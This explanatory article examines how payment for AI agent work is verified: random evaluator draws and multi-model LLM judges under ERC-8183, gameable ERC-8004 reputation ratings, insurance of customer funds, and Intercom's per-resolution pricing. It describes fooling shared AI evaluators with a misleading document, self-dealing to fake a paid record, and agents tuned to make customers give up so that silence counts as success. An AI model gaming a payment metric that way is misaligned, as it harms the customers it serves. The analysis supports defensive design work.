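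### Drawing evaluators at random

Choosing evaluators at random makes it harder to plant an ally in that role. In the later *ERC-8183* discussion, a developer posting as Bakugo32 describes an escrow system that draws each evaluator from a pool. Evaluators must deposit tokens and wait about 24 hours before they can receive jobs. A larger deposit improves an evaluator's chance of being selected, and the client has no part in the selection.

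Bakugo32 acknowledges that a dishonest provider could still join the pool and be drawn to evaluate its own job. Someone with 20% of the deposits would evaluate about 20% of jobs, including their own. A client could also join under another address and hope to reject work it had ordered, though Bakugo32 regards that problem as solved. Forum members suggested drawing again, perhaps up to three times, if the provider's address comes up, but this only catches a provider that joined the pool under the address it used for the job.

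The draw also favours evaluators with large deposits, even if they know nothing about the task's subject, such as tax law. A wrong verdict costs the provider the same whether the evaluator was ignorant or dishonest. So far the system has run on a test network where a faucet gives away the tokens, so there is little evidence of how well a deposit deters anyone.

### More models, the same mistakes

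A client could also require several models to agree. ThoughtProof, a company that sells this kind of checking, argues in the earlier part of the *ERC-8183* discussion that a single AI evaluator is a single point of failure. It reports a test in which models from three companies agreed on 49 of 50 clear cases and 40 of 50 difficult ones. Two of the three models were almost equally strict, so ThoughtProof counted only two levels of strictness. The company wrote the difficult cases itself, and agreement between models doesn't show that their verdict is right.

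Rui Sun and colleagues found that the voting rule can matter more than the number of votes. When Qwen3.5 9B and Gemma 4 E4B both had to approve an answer, 17 of the 72 weak answers passed. Adding a third model, Ministral 3 3B, and still requiring unanimity reduced this to 13, but more good answers went unpaid. When the same three models decided by majority vote, 34 weak answers passed.

Bonds also achieve less when evaluators share the same mistakes. An attacker can bribe the evaluators or mislead the model they all use, and will choose whichever is cheaper. If a misleading document costs 1 to write and fools every evaluator, raising the bonds from 100 to 1,000 won't stop this attacker.

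### Appeals

The *ERC-8183* draft has no dispute procedure, and a rejection or an expiry is final. In the draft's forum discussion, agenttech suggests adding an independent arbitrator who could review a verdict. A related draft, ERC-8210, would let a harmed client claim compensation from collateral that the responsible party had locked earlier.

An arbitrator needs evidence, but the escrow's records contain little more than a reference and a verdict, so the parties would have to preserve the work and the logs themselves. The arbitrator can also make mistakes or take bribes. Once the provider has withdrawn the money, an appeal can recover only what someone has deposited in advance. Holding the payment until the appeal period ends would avoid this, but honest providers would wait longer for their money.

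Other forum members want to change earlier steps in the procedure. One commenter in the *ERC-8183* discussion would make payment the default and put evidence on the blockchain only when someone objects, since disputes should be rare. This would be cheaper and would protect providers from evaluators who never respond. But the provider would still be paid if a customer didn't notice that her music plan was gone. Another commenter would let providers revise rejected work under the same escrow instead of starting a new job.

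### What an agent's reputation is worth

A client that can't check the work may still be able to check the provider's record. ERC-8004, an Ethereum standard for this purpose, has three public registries. One gives each agent an identity, another stores client feedback, and the third is meant for independent checks of the agent's work. Crapis and colleagues recommend that escrows report their outcomes to ERC-8004, so that a completed job counts in the provider's favour.

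*Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, June 2026) studies how people use these registries. It covers every registration and feedback record on three blockchains, from the launch in January and February until 13 May 2026.

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with a valid description and at least one declared service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
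| Feedback records | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Feedback with neither proof of payment nor a link to a task | 98.7% | 100.0% | 99.3% |
| Reviewers flagged as possibly the same person or group | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents left with no feedback after removing flagged reviewers | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |

Most of the 173,473 registrations are therefore placeholders. Even those that declare a service may not have a working one. The registry for independent checks, which is the part of the system closest to verifying work, had no confirmed deployment on any of the three main networks.

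The feedback is weak evidence of whether an agent did its job. Anyone except the agent's owner or operator can rate it, even without having hired it. On Base, only 6.2% of reviewers had ever sent the kind of transfer used for x402 payments in the digital dollar USDC. Rui Sun and colleagues later read 219 feedback documents about early Ethereum agents and found no task or job number in any of the places they searched.

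Xiong and colleagues flagged reviewers whose accounts got their first money from the same source. This suggests coordination but doesn't prove it, because strangers can receive their first coins from the same exchange. In the largest groups, the reviewers also rated many agents in turn with the same scores and labels, which looks more like automation than independent opinion.

Ratings are also cheap to manipulate. The registry's summary function takes a plain average, and the standard sets almost no limit on a rating. The most-rated agent had 1,552 ratings with an average of 99.9. To reduce that average to zero, an attacker would need a single rating x with

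(1,552 × 99.9 + x) / 1,553 = 0

so x is about −155,000, which the registry accepts. Even with ratings capped at 100, one more top rating would lift the median agent above 90. Submitting it costs about a quarter of a cent on Base, where the median agent had received about $0.70 in payments that the researchers could attribute to it.

The standard warns against averaging every rating and relies on users to select reviewers they trust. Services that rate the reviewers were meant to help users choose, but Xiong and colleagues found that these services did not yet exist. They recommend using the median rating, limiting each reviewer's influence and requiring proof of a real transaction.

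These remedies also have limits. Using the median protects against false ratings only when they are a minority, and flagged reviewers wrote 92.6% of the feedback on Base. Requiring proof of payment would make fake reviews more expensive but wouldn't prevent them. One operator could act as client, provider and evaluator in an *ERC-8183* job, approve its own work and recover its payment minus fees. It would then have a genuine record of a completed, paid job.

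### Insuring the money an agent handles

Escrow protects the agent's fee, but some agents also handle the customer's own money. If an agent loses $1,000 of that money in a currency trade, refunding its $2 fee covers little of the loss. The customer had to hand over the $1,000 before anyone could judge the result.

*Quantifying Trust* (April 2026) proposes handling the agent's fee separately from the customer's own funds, which it calls the principal. The fee goes into escrow, and an evaluator decides whether the agent gets it. A company acting as an underwriter can offer to cover the principal in return for a premium, as an insurer would. The underwriter estimates the chance of failure, sets the premium, and may require the agent's operator to lock up collateral.

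In the paper's example, a customer wants to exchange $10 for Canadian dollars. The agent's fee is $2, the premium is $0.20 and the collateral is $1. If the customer doesn't pay the premium or the operator refuses to post collateral, the job can proceed only if the customer explicitly accepts the risk. If an assistant agent represents the customer, releasing the funds requires approval from the assistant agent and from either the customer or the underwriter. After a covered failure, the underwriter pays up to an agreed limit.

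Hua and colleagues use a simple formula for the premium in their simulation:

premium = p × (M − D) × (1 + λ)

Here M is the customer's money, D the collateral, p the estimated chance of failure, and λ a markup for the underwriter's costs and profit. If M is 100, D is 50, p is 15% and λ is 0.2, the premium is 9. More collateral lowers the premium but gives the operator a reason to turn the job down.

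The researchers simulated 5,000 transactions with an average failure rate of 15%. With no markup, 44.6% of users bought cover and users' losses fell by 61%, but the underwriter ended 1,412 in debt. With a 100% markup, only 12.6% bought cover and losses fell by 24%. These loss figures leave out the premiums users paid. Some of the reduction came from jobs that never went ahead because the operator refused to post collateral.

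Underestimating risk was worse for the underwriter. When it treated every risky transaction as safe, cover was cheap and popular, and the underwriter lost 67,483. Hua and colleagues did not base the failure rates on real agents, so the results illustrate the trade-offs but do not predict losses. Three of the seven authors work either for t54.ai, whose account hosts the design's code, or on Virtuals' Agent Commerce Protocol.

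The simulation also assumes that everyone learns the true outcome after each job. In practice, an evaluator has to decide whether the agent earned its fee and whether a failure qualifies for compensation. A single verdict from a mistaken or bribed evaluator could both release the fee and block the customer's claim. Underwriters have a financial reason to investigate agents in advance, but after a loss they benefit if the evaluator finds that the policy doesn't apply.

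### When silence counts as success

Outside cryptocurrency, some companies already pay for AI customer service by result. In 2025, the software company Intercom charged $0.99 for each conversation its agent Fin resolved. It counted a conversation as resolved if the customer confirmed that the answer had helped, or left after the agent's last answer without asking for more help.

A shop, for example, pays Intercom, Intercom's software counts the resolutions, and the shop's customer supplies the evidence, often by doing nothing. Intercom gets paid when the customer stays silent, whereas a provider under *ERC-8183* goes unpaid if the evaluator doesn't respond.

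A customer who asks how to return a pair of shoes and then goes silent may have got her answer, given up, or decided to call instead. Suppose the shop is billed for 600 conversations in a month, and customers confirm that their problem was solved in only 150 of them. If a fifth of the 450 silent customers left without a solution, the shop would pay about $89 for 90 conversations (15% of the total) that solved nothing.

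The rule also affects which changes to the agent are profitable. Better answers raise the number of resolutions, but so does making the button for reaching a person harder to find. If the seller simply keeps whichever version produces more resolutions, it may unintentionally favor versions that make customers give up.

The shop has some protection that a client of an unknown blockchain agent lacks. It can read the conversations, see whether the same customer writes again, and cancel its contract. It could also ask a random sample of silent customers whether their problem was solved, and use the answers to negotiate the price. A contract could delay each charge for a week and drop it if the customer returned with the same question. This would miss customers who gave up without writing again, so the sample would still be useful.

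### How much fraud is there?

The published evidence doesn't show how often agents collect money for undone work through these systems. *ERC-8183* records can't be used to measure this because, as Rui Sun and colleagues prove, the same approved record can accompany good or bad work unless it contains evidence tied to the task. Counting refunds wouldn't help much either, because a rejection may be a correct verdict, an honest mistake or a client's theft of finished work, and without a dispute procedure nobody records which it was.

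Xiong and colleagues found widespread signs of manipulated ratings but did not try to establish whether anyone had lost money by relying on them. They also had trouble matching payments to agents, since several agents can share a wallet. A count of billed resolutions is similarly incomplete because it combines customers who got help with customers who gave up. The two groups can only be separated by asking the customers who went silent.
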